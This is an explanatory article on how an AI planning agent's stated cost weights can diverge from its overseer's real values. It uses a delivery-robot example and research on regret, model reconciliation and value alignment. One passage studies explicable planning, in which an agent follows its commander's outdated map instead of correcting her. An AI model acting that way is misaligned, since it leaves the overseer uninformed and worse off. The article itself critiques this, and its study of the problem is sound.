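# When an AI agent and its human overseer value the costs of a plan differently

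## What does it mean for an agent and its overseer to value costs differently?

An AI agent that plans works out a sequence of actions before it acts, and usually more than one sequence would reach the goal. To choose among them, the agent needs a measure of what each one costs in time, money, battery charge or disturbance to other people. A person supplies that measure, and the agent looks for the plan that scores best on it. If the measure differs from what the person cares about, the agent can plan without error and still recommend a plan she would reject. Researchers in automated planning, decision analysis and AI alignment have all worked on this mismatch, mostly under different names.

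In an invented example, a delivery robot has to carry a parcel across an office building. It can take any of three routes, which differ in how long they take and how many private rooms they cross. The overseer, the person who set the task and may accept or reject the plan, has told the robot that each minute and each private room has a cost of 1.

| Route | Minutes | Private rooms | Cost at 1 per room (stated) | Cost at 5 per room (the overseer's own) |
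|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 3 | 13 | 25 |
| B | 14 | 1 | 15 | 19 |
| C | 20 | 0 | 20 | 20 |

The robot proposes A. If the overseer had compared the routes herself, she would have counted each room as five minutes and picked B. B takes 4 minutes longer than A but keeps the robot out of 2 rooms. Avoiding those rooms is worth 2 minutes at the stated weight of one minute per room, which doesn't justify the extra time, but it is worth 10 minutes at her weight, which makes B better by 6.

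Sukkerd, Simmons and Garlan (2020), in *Tradeoff-Focused Contrastive Explanation for MDP Planning*, studied almost the same situation in an experiment. Their robot delivers a package inside a building and trades travel time against expected collisions and intrusion into private and semi-private areas. Each participant received a "cost profile", which gave a dollar amount per unit of each concern (one dollar per second of travel, for instance), and had to judge whether the robot's route was the best one under that profile. In half the scenarios, the robot had planned with a different, randomly drawn set of weights. Sukkerd and colleagues call these scenarios "preference-misaligned" and regard some such misalignment as inevitable in real use.

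### Plans, weights and regret

A *plan* is a sequence of actions that takes the agent from the present situation to the goal. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati, 2024) gives the usual formal definition of a planning problem, which consists of a set of facts that can be true or false, a set of actions that change those facts, a starting state, a goal, and a cost function that assigns every action a positive number. The cost of a plan is the sum of the costs of its actions, and a plan is *optimal* if no other valid plan costs less. Whether a plan is optimal therefore depends on the cost function, and Route A is optimal under the robot's cost function.

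A single number per action hides what went into it. A *cost attribute* is one thing that a plan uses up or harms, here minutes and private rooms, and a *weight* is the number that fixes how much one unit of the attribute counts in the total. With $x_i(\pi)$ for the amount of attribute $i$ that plan $\pi$ uses, and $w_i$ for its weight, the total cost is a *weighted sum*:

$$C_w(\pi) = w_1 x_1(\pi) + w_2 x_2(\pi) + \dots + w_n x_n(\pi)$$

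Only the ratios between weights affect the choice. If the overseer had stated 2 per minute and 2 per room, the routes would total 26, 30 and 40, and the robot would still propose A. A minute has weight 1 in the example, so every total is equivalent to a number of minutes.

The *stated costs* are the attributes and weights that the agent received and optimises. The overseer's *implicit valuation* is the set of weights that would reproduce her choices when she knows what each plan involves, including weights for things nobody mentioned to the agent. She need not have the number 5 in mind. Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues (2014), in *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making*, remark that the weighing may be "implicit and hidden" in the user's thinking, but that it still happens whenever she chooses a plan. Omitting an attribute from the stated costs in effect gives it a stated weight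 of zero. If nobody had told the robot about private rooms, the three routes would have stated costs of 10, 14 and 20.

*Regret* measures what the mismatch costs her. Writing $w^*$ for the implicit valuation, the regret of a plan is its cost to the overseer minus the cost to her of the best plan available:

$$R(\pi) = C_{w^*}(\pi) - \min_{\pi'} C_{w^*}(\pi')$$

For route A this is 25 − 19 = 6, a loss she would rate as equal to six minutes. *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (Regan and Boutilier, 2012) defines regret in the same way for policies, which are rules that specify an action for every state the agent might be in.

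A higher total cost does not by itself mean regret. Suppose the overseer also minds wear on the lift, which she would put at 4, and all three routes use the lift once. Every total rises by 4, but B is still the best route and A is still 6 worse, so leaving the wear out of the stated costs did no harm. *From Questions to Decisions* (2026), a benchmark for language-model agents that question people before committing to a plan, applies the same rule. In one of its problems, the true price of glucose syrup lowers the best achievable profit but doesn't change the best blend of ingredients, so an agent that never asks about the price incurs no regret.

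Some plans never have the lowest total cost, whatever positive weights are used. For example, a fourth route that took 16 minutes and went through 2 rooms would be slower and more intrusive than B, so B would always have a lower total cost. A *Pareto-optimal* plan is one that no other plan beats on one attribute without being worse on another. Routes A, B and C are all Pareto-optimal, so the robot and the overseer can rank them differently without either making a mistake. The route with the lowest total cost changes from A to B at a room price somewhere between 1 and 5, and that price is called a *switching point*.

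A weighted sum cannot represent some preferences, and an overseer who holds them has no implicit valuation as defined here. Imagine a route of 13 minutes through 2 rooms. No other route beats it on both counts, so it is Pareto-optimal. But A has a lower weighted sum whenever a room counts for less than 3 minutes, and B does whenever a room counts for more than 1, so no set of weights makes this route the best. An overseer could still prefer it as a compromise. Roijers and colleagues describe a similar case, in which the owner of mining equipment sends it to a middling site that yields some of each of two minerals, because this partly satisfies clients with different interests. No set of weights would reproduce that choice, so a weighted sum can only approximate the preferences behind it. Roijers and colleagues describe the linear form as a common assumption in the field.

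### Disagreements that look the same

*Explainable Planning* (Fox, Long and Magazzeni, 2017) lists the questions people ask a planner, including why it did not do what they would have done. The paper points out that any answer presupposes a metric, since one plan may be longer but cheaper than another, and which is better depends on the relative values of time and money. So when the overseer rejects plan A and asks for plan B, a natural explanation is that the overseer and the agent weight the costs differently. Three other faults produce the same rejection, and changing the weights would fix none of them.

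Suppose the robot already has the right weight, 5 per room, and proposes A anyway. By its own stated weights, A costs 25 and B costs 19, so the planner simply failed to find the lowest-cost plan. *The Metric-FF Planning System* (2011) explains that *Metric-FF*, a planner that minimises a weighted sum of cost variables, does not guarantee that its first plan is optimal, because it guides its search with an estimate of the remaining cost that can be too high. Other planners ignore cost while searching. *PDDL2.1* (2011), which defines a language for writing down planning problems, reports that many entrants in an international planning competition used the cost formula only to score a plan after they had found it. An overseer can check for this kind of error by comparing the costs of both routes under the stated weights. If B costs less there too, the weights are not why the robot proposed A.

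Now suppose both parties hold weights of 1 and 1, but one of the three rooms on route A is an isolation room that no robot may enter. The overseer rejects A again, this time because the robot lacks that constraint. Roijers and colleagues treat constraints differently from objectives, because any plan that breaks a constraint ranks below every plan that keeps them all, however well it does otherwise. In everyday use the difference may not show, since a very high penalty for entering the isolation room would keep the robot off A just as a ban would. But if B and C are both blocked, a robot with the penalty goes through the isolation room, while a robot with the ban reports that it has no plan.

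A goal can be left out in the same way. *Goal Alignment* (Mechergui and Sreedharan, 2023) describes a household robot asked for a cup of tea. The robot uses the nearest leaves, which are poor, when the person had hoped for good ones. The paper calls a stated goal misaligned if some sequence of actions achieves it without achieving what the person was after. The line between goals and costs is not perfectly sharp. Quality is better treated as an attribute with a weight if the person would accept poor leaves to get the tea ten minutes sooner, but it belongs in the goal if tea from those leaves does not count as what they asked for at all.

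Finally, the agent and its overseer may disagree about facts. Suppose both use weights of 1 and 1 and no room is forbidden, but the overseer believes that movers have blocked a corridor on route A, so that it will take 18 minutes. For her, A then costs 21 and B costs 15. She may be right, or the movers may have left at noon. Sreedharan and colleagues handle this by giving the human a separate model of the agent, so the same plan can have different costs in the agent's model and in hers. In Mechergui and Sreedharan's extension of the tea story, the person tells the robot to fetch a ladder and climb up to the good leaves, unaware that it cannot climb ladders. The misunderstanding has nothing to do with how either of them values costs. Such mistakes are also why the definition of implicit valuation requires *informed* choices. If the overseer picks B because of a blockage that is not there,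 we cannot infer from her choice how much weight she gives to a private room.

The weight an overseer gives a cost can depend on her factual beliefs, though. She may give each private room crossed a weight of 5 because she assumes that the robot beeps as it goes through, then lower it to 1 when she learns that it is silent. In that case, she was using "private rooms crossed" as a stand-in for disturbance, and part of the apparent disagreement over weights was a disagreement over how much disturbance a crossing causes. Anyone who wants to know how much weight she gives a crossing has to settle the facts with her first.

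### Where the subject comes from

The idea that a person writes down a plan's costs comes from automated planning. PDDL2.1 gave problem descriptions an optional field, the *plan metric*, which holds the formula for judging a plan. The same starting state and goal can have entirely different optimal plans under different metrics. One sample formula weights a car's fuel twice as heavily as a truck's. *Taming Numbers and Durations in the Model Checking Integrated Planning System* (2011) shows the effect of changing the metric on a problem about flying passengers between cities. When the formula counted only fuel, the planner used slow flights. When it weighted a unit of time ten times as heavily as a unit of fuel, the planner used some fast flights and added refuelling stops to save time. In PDDL2.1, an overseer can only include a cost in the metric if the problem description tracks the quantities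 involved. In its driving example, a planner can minimise fuel but not distance, because the description doesn't record distance.

*Mission-Aligned Learning-Informed Control of Autonomous Systems* (2025) still uses this format. It gives a robot the tasks of delivering medication and preparing a meal, and scores each action on navigation time, safety of the location, battery use, proximity and approach preferences, each with its own weight.

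Work on planning mostly takes such weights as given. Decision analysis, the systematic study of how to make hard choices, is more concerned with where they come from, and its branch multi-attribute utility theory deals with choices that have several competing objectives. Drawing on that theory, Roijers and colleagues point out that setting weights in advance forces a person to judge hypothetical trade-offs, which can be much harder than choosing among actual alternatives. Decision analysts therefore usually show people the alternatives before asking about their preferences, whereas the robot's overseer had to set the weight for a private room before she had seen any route. The use of regret as a measure also comes from decision theory. Regan and Boutilier trace the rule of minimising the worst possible regret to Savage, who suggested it without endorsing it.

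In AI the problem goes back at least to 1960, when the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that people who use a machine they cannot easily interrupt had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) quotes that line and formalizes the worry as the problem of value alignment. The paper models it as a game between a human and a robot. Both receive the human's reward, but only the human knows what the reward is.

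Their worked example is a simple disagreement about weights. A person wants office supplies, and each paperclip is worth $\theta$ to her and each staple $1-\theta$, where $\theta$ lies between 0 and 1. The robot can make 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. The mixed batch is worth 50 to her whatever $\theta$ is, and the 90 paperclips are worth $90\theta$. If her true $\theta$ is 0.8 and the robot assumes 0.5, it makes the mixed batch instead of the paperclips, which are worth 72 to her, so the regret is 22.

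Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this with the principal–agent problem in economics, in which an employer designs incentives for an employee who has his own goals. They argue that misalignment in AI arises entirely because the robot doesn't know the human's reward, since anyone who could write down the correct reward could program it in. This fits the delivery robot, which has no stake in route A and would propose B as soon as somebody corrected the weight. It applies less clearly to an agent whose training has left it with ways of weighing outcomes that nobody wrote down.

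### Why the moment before adoption matters

Roijers and colleagues separate planning from execution and put a selection phase between them, in which someone picks one of the available plans. This is when the overseer can most easily change the plan, because she can exchange A for B with a single sentence. Once the robot has crossed two of the three rooms, it has already disturbed the people in them, and correcting the weights will not undo that.

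Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, argued that because machines act faster than people over a limited range of tasks, human criticism of what they do may have no effect until long after it is relevant. He imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity, whose owner goes bankrupt making unsalable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Wiener added that the power to intervene is not enough, because a person may lack the information she needs to know when to use it. An overseer whose screen reads "10 minutes" has no reason to press a stop button.

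Review has a cost too, and nobody can inspect every action of a busy agent. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) uses a simple model to weigh the cost of review against the harm from unreviewed actions, which grows as errors build on earlier errors. When the expected harm from one unreviewed action is about a third of the cost of reviewing it, the best policy is to review roughly a fifth of actions. At four fifths of the review cost, almost every action should be reviewed, and once the harm exceeds the review cost, every action should be. The paper acknowledges that these figures depend on parameters chosen for illustration. The model also counts no cost for a reviewed action beyond the review itself, which amounts to assuming that the reviewer catches every error. For route A, the overseer would have to see the three rooms as well as the ten minutes, and realise that B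 was available.

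## Why would a person set costs that do not match what they value?

In the delivery example, the overseer told the robot that a private room costs as much as one minute, although her choices implied a cost of five. She had no reason to mislead the robot, and nobody was in a better position to know what she wanted. Research on planning and human judgement suggests several explanations for errors like hers, and the right fix depends on which explanation applies.

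### Costs that nobody thought of

People forget things that matter to them, even in decisions they take seriously. In *Generating Objectives*, Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008) asked participants to list their objectives for consequential decisions. In all three studies, participants left out nearly half of the objectives they later identified as relevant, and they rated the missing objectives almost as important as the ones they had listed. The researchers found the same pattern in a strategic decision at a high-tech firm.

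A missing attribute adds nothing to the total cost, so a planner will increase it by any amount to save a little of something else. If the overseer had listed only minutes, the robot would have crossed ten more private rooms to arrive one second sooner.

The figure of nearly half may somewhat overstate how much people forget. People recognise objectives more easily than they recall them, and they may agree that one matters only because someone has just mentioned it. But these participants were making decisions for themselves, whereas someone who writes down costs for a robot must also foresee what the robot might do, and so has more to overlook.

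Prompts can help people name some of the objectives they would otherwise leave out. Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2010), in *Improving the Generation of Decision Objectives*, found that participants listed more objectives when they saw the names of categories. Participants also listed more when they were challenged to do better and warned that important objectives were missing. Neither prompt lowered the quality of the lists, and the other prompts tested helped less. An agent could similarly ask about "people along the route" or "wear on equipment" before it plans.

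### Costs chosen with a different plan in mind

A person may also leave something out because she believes the agent cannot get it wrong. Mechergui and Sreedharan, whose tea-making robot used the nearest and worst leaves, trace misstated goals to this kind of belief. Their model of how the error arises has four steps:

1. The person has a model of the agent, which covers the actions it can take, what each action does, and the situation it starts from. Any of this may be wrong.
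2. She works out what the agent would do in that model if she gave it a certain goal, and she states a goal whose expected plan would satisfy her.
3. The agent plans for the stated goal in its own model, where other actions may be possible.
4. The agent produces a plan that reaches the stated goal but may lack something that the expected plan would have brought about.

A person who asks for tea doesn't specify that it should contain water, because she cannot imagine tea made any other way. For the same reason, asking her whether her stated goal is complete won't help. Mechergui and Sreedharan instead have the agent ask about particular facts, such as whether she would mind tea made without water.

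They treat every action as equally costly and place the error in the goal, but the same four steps can also produce a wrong weight. Suppose the overseer believes that the doors on route A are locked, so the robot must choose between B and C. B has a lower cost than C whether she sets the weight at 1 or 5 per room, so she expects the robot to take B either way and has no reason to think hard about the number. But the robot has a pass that opens the doors, and at 1 per room it takes A.

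To recover the missing part of a goal, Mechergui and Sreedharan use a plan that the person describes herself. The agent simulates her plan in *her* model and notes every fact that holds at the end. Whatever she wants must be among those facts. If the agent can bring all of them about in some way of its own, it does so without asking anything. Otherwise it has to ask about individual facts, and it estimates the probability that she wants a fact $f$ from how well $f$ would explain her plan:

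$$p(f) \propto e^{-\beta\,|C(\pi_H) - C(\pi_f)|}$$

Here $C(\pi_H)$ is the cost of her plan, $C(\pi_f)$ is the lowest cost of any plan in her model that achieves both the stated goal and $f$, and $\beta$ is how closely people are assumed to plan optimally. Fetching a ladder is wasted effort if any tea will do, but it makes sense if she wants the good leaves on the high shelf, so the probability that she cares about the quality of the leaves is high.

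Mechergui and Sreedharan tried this on 25 standard planning problems. In 13 of them, the agent found a suitable plan without a single question. In the worst case it asked about 29 questions on average, out of a possible 55. No people took part. The researchers created the "human" model by randomly deleting conditions and effects from the planner's own, and they gave the agent full access to it. A real agent would have to find out what its overseer believes, which may be harder than finding out what she wants. (The same two researchers later extended the approach from goals to numerical rewards.)

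The method in *Inferring Implicit Goals Across Differing Task Models* (Tulli, Vasileiou and colleagues, 2026) requires only a set of models that the person might hold. In the paper's main example, a tourist asks for a plan to get to an art museum. She doesn't know about the metro and expects to travel above ground, across the river and through the city centre, which she wants to see. She doesn't mention the centre because she thinks every route passes through it. The agent knows about the metro and about roadworks on the streets, so it sends her underground, and she reaches the museum without seeing the centre.

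A *bottleneck* is a place that every successful route must pass through. Tulli and colleagues treat each bottleneck in the person's possible models as an *implicit subgoal*, something she may want but hasn't mentioned. The agent looks for a plan that visits all of them. If there is none, it first asks her about the bottlenecks it cannot reach at all. Tulli and colleagues prove that this order minimises the expected number of questions. The agent cannot tell whether any plan would satisfy her until she says whether she needs the unreachable places, and her answers may make questions about the reachable ones unnecessary.

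In simulated mazes with 64 cells, the method needed 3.2 questions on average, compared with 11.6 for asking about every bottleneck. It saved no questions in a simpler four-room layout. Fifty-four people also compared two robots. One asked a single targeted question, and the other asked about every possible location or action, which took 22 questions in a museum-tour scenario and five in a coffee-making scenario. Thirty-seven people (68.5%) said they would buy the robot that asked one question. In the coffee scenario alone, 17 of 26 said so, which was not a statistically significant majority.

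This shows that people dislike long questionnaires, but we can learn little from it about how often they have implicit subgoals, because the researchers wrote those subgoals into the scenarios. The method also treats every answer as correct, but participants chose the answers that matched the best course of action only 68.1% of the time.

### Weights that ignore how much the plans differ

An overseer who remembers every attribute and understands the robot perfectly still has to put numbers on what she values. Suppose she says that privacy and time are equally important. An engineer enters 1 per minute and 1 per room, and the robot takes route A. But she may have meant that the whole difference in privacy between the routes, 3 rooms, matters as much as the whole difference in time, 10 minutes. A room is then worth 3.3 minutes. Routes A and C cost 20 each and B costs 17.3, so the robot should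 take B.

Decision analysts usually attach a weight to an attribute's whole range, from the worst available outcome to the best, whereas the robot's weights apply to a single unit. Either convention works if people use it consistently. The overseer values avoiding one room at 5 minutes, so the 3-room range is worth 15 minutes. The time range is worth 10, so privacy should get 60% of the total weight and time 40%. In a larger building, where routes crossed from 0 to 30 rooms and times still varied by 10 minutes, the privacy range would be worth 150 minutes, and privacy should get about 94%.

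People adjust their weights much less than this. In *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements*, von Nitzsch and Weber (1993) varied the ranges and found that participants changed their weights by less than the theory requires under both methods tested. On an index where 0 means no adjustment and 1 means full adjustment, the average was 0.34. In *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models*, Fischer (1995) ran two more experiments and found that when people rated importance directly, their weights did not respond to the range. If the overseer kept her 60–40 split in the larger building, she would in effect be valuing a room at half a minute, a tenth of what she had implied before, even though she hadn't changed her mind about privacy.

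One possible defence of such people, suggested by Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt (1978) in *Are Importance Weights Sensitive to the Range of Alternatives*, is that they have a plausible range in mind when they judge importance, and see no reason to revise their weights when the alternatives change a little. An overseer who has worked in many offices might think of a typical building rather than this one. But von Nitzsch and Weber found that weights based on such an intuitive range were no better than weights elicited over other ranges. Even if the defence is right, the agent would need to know which building she had in mind before it could turn her answer into a price.

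The usual remedy is *swing weighting*, which asks the overseer to compare changes across the full range of each attribute. She imagines a route with the worst outcome on every attribute, here one that takes 20 minutes and passes through 3 rooms. She then chooses whether to cut the time to 10 minutes or the rooms to 0, the best value of each. If she chooses the rooms, that swing gets 100 points, and she rates the time swing in proportion. If she gives the time swing 67 points, avoiding one room is worth 100/3 ≈ 33 points and saving one minute is worth 67/10 ≈ 6.7, so avoiding a room is worth about 5 minutes.

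The overseer can only answer if she knows the ranges. Two runs of the planner would supply them, since the fastest route takes 10 minutes and goes through 3 rooms, while the most private takes 20 minutes and goes through none. Swing weighting may still not remove all of the bias. Fischer's experiments tested direct ratings, swing weights and weights from explicit trade-offs. Scores on the same index ranged from 0.12 to 0.78, so none reached full adjustment.

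### Prices made up on the spot, and trades people refuse

In the explanations so far, the overseer has a price for a private room and fails to convey it. The psychologist Paul Slovic argued that people often have no such price until someone asks, and then construct one from whatever the question brings to mind. The classic evidence is his work with Sarah Lichtenstein on pairs of bets, one offering a good chance of a small win and the other a small chance of a large one. Many people chose the safer bet but demanded a higher price to sell the riskier one, and neither response is obviously their true preference.

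Weights show similar effects. Von Nitzsch and Weber found less bias when they derived weights by a regression procedure than when people stated ratios directly, so the importance of an attribute depended partly on how they measured it. *Behavioral influences on weight judgments in multiattribute decision making* (Weber and Borcherding, 1993) reviews influences of this kind. An overseer's implicit valuation may therefore be a range rather than a single number. Often this does no harm. If one method gives 4 minutes per room and another gives 5, route B is best either way. But if the second method gives 7, route C is best under that method, and making either method more precise will not settle which answer is hers.

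Some people refuse to trade certain values against others, especially against money. Jonathan Baron and Mark Spranca called these *protected values*. An overseer might say that no amount of time saved could justify sending the robot into an isolation room. No finite cost for entering it would reflect her view, so the agent should record her refusal as a constraint rather than a very high penalty.

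However, a person who refuses a trade-off in general may accept it in a particular case. The same overseer might let the robot in if the parcel held an urgent medicine that could not be delivered any other way. If so, she did have a trade-off in mind, but she was only asked to weigh the robot's entry against minutes.

### When a rejection rests on a mistake

A choice can reflect what a person doesn't know as easily as what she values, so a rejected plan doesn't prove that the stated costs were wrong. Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, give the example of Alice, who wants coffee and would much rather go to a family bakery than to a fast-food place. The bakery is in a closed courtyard that can only be reached through an unlocked building. Alice doesn't realise that she can walk through the building, so she goes to the fast-food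 place. An observer who assumes that she knows the way concludes that she prefers fast food.

Rane and colleagues turned this story into maze puzzles and compared two programs that infer preferences from a person's path. One assumed that the walker knew about every passage, and the other estimated her knowledge and preferences together. A simulated walker who did not use the passages could reach her favourite goal in only one of three mazes. The program that assumed full knowledge picked the wrong favourite with high confidence, while the other picked the right one. When 100 people judged the same paths, their inferences were much closer to those of the program that allowed for ignorance.

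Suppose the delivery robot's overseer shares its weights of 1 and 1, and rejects A only because she wrongly believes that movers are blocking a corridor. If the robot attributed her rejection to her feelings about privacy, it would have to raise its weight on private rooms above 2 to give B the lowest total. It would then take detours around private rooms on later deliveries for no benefit to her. If it instead tells her that the movers have left, she can accept A.

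Researchers in planning call this remedy *model reconciliation*. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2018), in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, define it as finding a set of corrections $E$ to the person's model $M_H$ such that the agent's plan $\pi^*$ is also optimal in the corrected model:

$$C(\pi^*, M_H + E) = \min_{\pi} C(\pi, M_H + E)$$

The agent only has to correct enough errors to make its plan come out best. The smallest set of corrections that does so is a *minimally complete explanation*. The news about the movers would be one, even if the overseer were also wrong about the colour of the carpet.

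Chakraborti and colleagues tested the idea with a simulated rescue robot inside a collapsed building, whose human commander had only a map from before the disaster. Each of 27 participants played the commander on 12 maps and judged whether the robot's route was optimal. They earned 50 points for a correct judgement, lost 20 for a wrong one and lost 5 for requesting an explanation, which consisted of corrections to their map. Most of those who asked for corrections then judged the route correctly. In a separate experiment, participants had to explain routes to a teammate with a faulty map. Most listed every difference between the maps, but those who had to keep their explanations short mostly gave minimally complete ones. Some also compared the costs of the alternatives.

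The rules of the game fixed what made a route good, so the commander and the robot could disagree only about the map. An overseer who puts the cost of a room at 5 would still reject route A after hearing about the movers. Telling the overseer the facts is therefore a simple way to check the weights. If she then changes her mind, the weights can stay as they are; otherwise, they are the more likely cause of the disagreement.

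The agent can also avoid the argument by doing what she expects, which is known as *explicable planning*. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2017), in *Balancing Explicability and Explanations*, let the agent choose a plan $\pi$ and a set of corrections $E$ that together minimise

$$|E| + \alpha\,\bigl(C(\pi) - C^*\bigr)$$

where $|E|$ is the number of corrections, $C^*$ is the cost of the agent's best plan, and $\alpha$ says how much extra plan cost counts against one more correction. With a high $\alpha$ the agent keeps its best plan and explains it, and with a low $\alpha$ it falls in with her expectations. In the rescue game, the robot's best plans cost 5.5 on average and took 2.5 corrections to justify. Compromise plans cost 8.5 and took one. Plans that were already optimal on the commander's outdated map needed no corrections but cost 16. Participants still asked for an explanation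 of those plans about a third of the time.

Conforming to the commander's expectations makes sense when the radio link is poor or she is too busy to listen. Otherwise it can leave her worse off. The robot's route costs nearly three times as much, by a standard she shares, because nobody told her that her map was out of date.

### Plans people prefer and plans that help them

People can also misjudge a plan when nobody has given them false information. *A Good Plan is Hard to Find* (Balepur, Shu and colleagues, 2025) compared the plans people like with the plans that work for them. A language model wrote two step-by-step plans for a person to follow for each of 300 questions, which were either multi-step mathematics problems or trivia questions that required several look-ups. The 126 participants saw both plans and picked the one they thought would help them answer faster or more accurately.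 They then received one of the two at random and had 180 seconds to work through it with a calculator or a web search.

This produced 5,584 comparisons and 4,388 attempts to carry out a plan. Because some participants were more skilled than others, Balepur and colleagues fitted a statistical model from educational testing that separates a person's ability from the difficulty of the task. The plan that made a question easier counted as the more helpful of the pair. The plan that most users preferred was the more helpful one 52.0% of the time in mathematics and 55.7% in trivia, where tossing a coin would score 50%. (A tied vote counted as half.)

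Participants did about equally well with plans they had picked and plans they had passed over, so individual taste does not explain the gap. They tended to favour plans with fewer steps, which helped somewhat in trivia but made no measurable difference in mathematics. Balepur and colleagues read all 129 cases in which most users preferred the less helpful plan. In one, participants had to work out a basketball player's three-pointers per game from her total points over 15 games and her other scoring per game. Most people preferred to add up her points across all the games and divide at the end. Of those who followed that plan, 30% answered correctly on the first try, while everyone who worked it out per game got it right. In other cases, a plan looked fine until a web search returned an irrelevant page.

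The result applies only partly to agents' plans. Everyone in the study wanted a quick and correct answer, so the study could not show differences in values. The participants wrongly predicted how a plan would go. The delivery robot's overseer has little to predict if she can see accurate figures for minutes and rooms. If she were reviewing a forty-step plan for reorganising a company's files, she would have to guess how long it would take and what it might disrupt, so her first impression would deserve much less trust.

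### Should the stated cost or the rejection stand?

When the facts are settled and the overseer still rejects the plan, there is a case for holding her to the costs she stated. She may have had time to think when she set them, and she may have meant them for every delivery, not just this one. An overseer who is running late is likely to reject any slow route, and a weight on private rooms does little for the people in them if she can drop it whenever she is in a hurry. If the office agreed on the weight with the people who work there, it may not be hers alone to change. The participants in Balepur and colleagues' study also show how poorly people can judge a plan by its look.

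However, the overseer's stated weight was also a judgement, and she made it about plans she had not seen. When she stated her costs, she may have forgotten an attribute, had false expectations, or ignored how much the plans could differ on an attribute. Her rejection of a plan may be the first sign of any of these errors. She also has to live with the result. Although Balepur and colleagues have doubts about preferences, they warn that giving people only what helps them risks being paternalistic.

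Much of this conflict goes away if the agent treats the current plan and the weights for future plans as separate decisions. The agent should normally accept the overseer's rejection of the current plan, unless doing so would override a rule made to protect someone else. Accepting it also risks little in the delivery example. If the stated weights are right, taking B instead of A leaves the overseer worse off by the equivalent of 2 minutes, whereas insisting on A leaves her worse off by 6 if her actual weight for private rooms is 5. Insisting would be better on average only if the stated weights were more than three times as likely to be right as the weight of 5. Changing the weights needs stronger evidence, because a new weight for private rooms will affect every later delivery, and a single rejection of A is consistent with any weight above 2.

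## How much harm does a wrong cost do?

The overseer's own price for a private room is 5 minutes, but the robot would have proposed route B, the one she prefers, at any price between 2 and 6. If a room costs $w$ minutes, the routes cost

$$A:\ 10+3w \qquad B:\ 14+w \qquad C:\ 20$$

A and B tie when $w=2$, and B and C tie when $w=6$. The robot takes A below the first switching point, B between the two, and C above the second.

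The size of an error in a weight is therefore a poor guide to how much harm the error does. The table below keeps the stated weight at 1, so the robot always proposes A, and varies how much the overseer values a room.

| Her price per room | Error in the stated price | Her best route | Its cost to her | Cost of A to her | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9 | 0.9 | A | 15.7 | 15.7 | 0 |
| 2.1 | 1.1 | B | 16.1 | 16.3 | 0.2 |
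| 5 | 4 | B | 19 | 25 | 6 |
| 10 | 9 | C | 20 | 40 | 20 |

An error of 0.9 does no harm. The error of 4 is less than four times as large as the error of 1.1, but it causes thirty times as much regret. The direction of the error also matters. If the stated price were 10 and a room were worth only 1 to her, the robot would take C at a cost of 20 when A would have cost her 13, a regret of 7. An equally large error in the other direction causes a regret of 20.

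Regret rises gradually as her own price moves past a switching point, because the two routes cost her the same there. But it can jump when the stated price crosses that point. If her own price for a room is 5 and the switching point is 2, a stated price of 1.9 gives a regret of 6 and a stated price of 2.1 gives none. Whoever sets the stated price therefore only needs to get it on the correct side of 2.

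*Sensitivity analysis* means varying the weights to see when the recommendation changes. With three routes on a list, it takes a few lines of algebra. A planner that has to search for its routes can find the switching points by running several times:

1. It runs once with a price of 0 and once with a very high price, and gets A and C.
2. It works out the price at which those two tie, which is 3.33.
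3. It plans again at that price and finds B, which costs 17.3 when A and C both cost 20.
4. It repeats the last two steps for A and B, and for B and C. At prices of 2 and 6 it finds nothing cheaper, so these are the switching points.

If the same plan has the lowest total cost at two values of a weight, it also has the lowest total cost at every value between them, because each plan's total cost changes at a constant rate as the weight rises. Two runs, one at each end of a weight's plausible range, can therefore show that uncertainty about that weight doesn't affect which plan is best. Several uncertain weights take more runs, because the points where the best plan changes become lines or surfaces.

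### An upper limit on regret

A short calculation limits the regret for any number of attributes. Let $\pi$ be the robot's plan and $\pi^*$ the plan that is best for the overseer. Her weight for attribute $i$ is $w_i^*$ and the stated weight is $w_i$. If we write each of her weights as the stated weight plus an error, the regret splits into two parts:

$$R(\pi)=\bigl[C_w(\pi)-C_w(\pi^*)\bigr]+\sum_i (w_i^*-w_i)\bigl(x_i(\pi)-x_i(\pi^*)\bigr)$$

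The robot chose $\pi$ because no plan has a lower stated cost, so the part in square brackets is never positive. Dropping it gives

$$R(\pi)\le\sum_i (w_i^*-w_i)\bigl(x_i(\pi)-x_i(\pi^*)\bigr)$$

In the example, the weight on rooms is off by 4, and A crosses 2 more rooms than B, so the regret is at most 8. The actual regret is 6. The bound is 2 higher because we dropped the difference between the plans' costs under the stated weights, where A costs 13 and B costs 15.

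An error in a weight thus does harm only in proportion to how much the two plans differ on that attribute. Leaving out the wear on the lift did no harm because every route uses the lift once. Nobody knows $\pi^*$ in advance, but we often know the range of each attribute. Route A crosses 3 rooms and no route can cross fewer than 0, so if the error is 4 per room, the overseer's loss can't exceed 12. If the robot's route crossed 30 rooms, the same error could lose her 120.

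The bound on regret assumes that the planner finds the plan with the lowest stated cost. If the stated cost of its plan could be as much as 3 above the lowest, the bound rises by 3.

### An attribute with no price

Suppose there is a fourth route, E, which takes 9 minutes and crosses 8 rooms. At the stated weight of 1 per room, E costs 17 and the robot still takes A. If nobody had mentioned rooms, their weight would be zero and the robot would pick E, because 9 minutes is less than A's 10. E costs the overseer 49 and B costs her 19, so her regret would be 30. Without E, the same omission would have sent the robot down A, with a regret of only 6.

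Each step to a faster route saves fewer minutes per room than the one before. Going from C to B saves 6 minutes for one room, going from B to A saves 2 minutes per room, and going from A to E saves 0.2. These three rates are also the switching points.

Even a rough estimate of the cost helps a lot. Any estimate above 0.2 minutes (12 seconds) a room keeps the robot from choosing E. If the overseer guessed 0.3, she would be wrong by 4.7 but would still cut her regret from 30 to 6. Raising the guess from 0.3 to 1.9 would not reduce her regret further.

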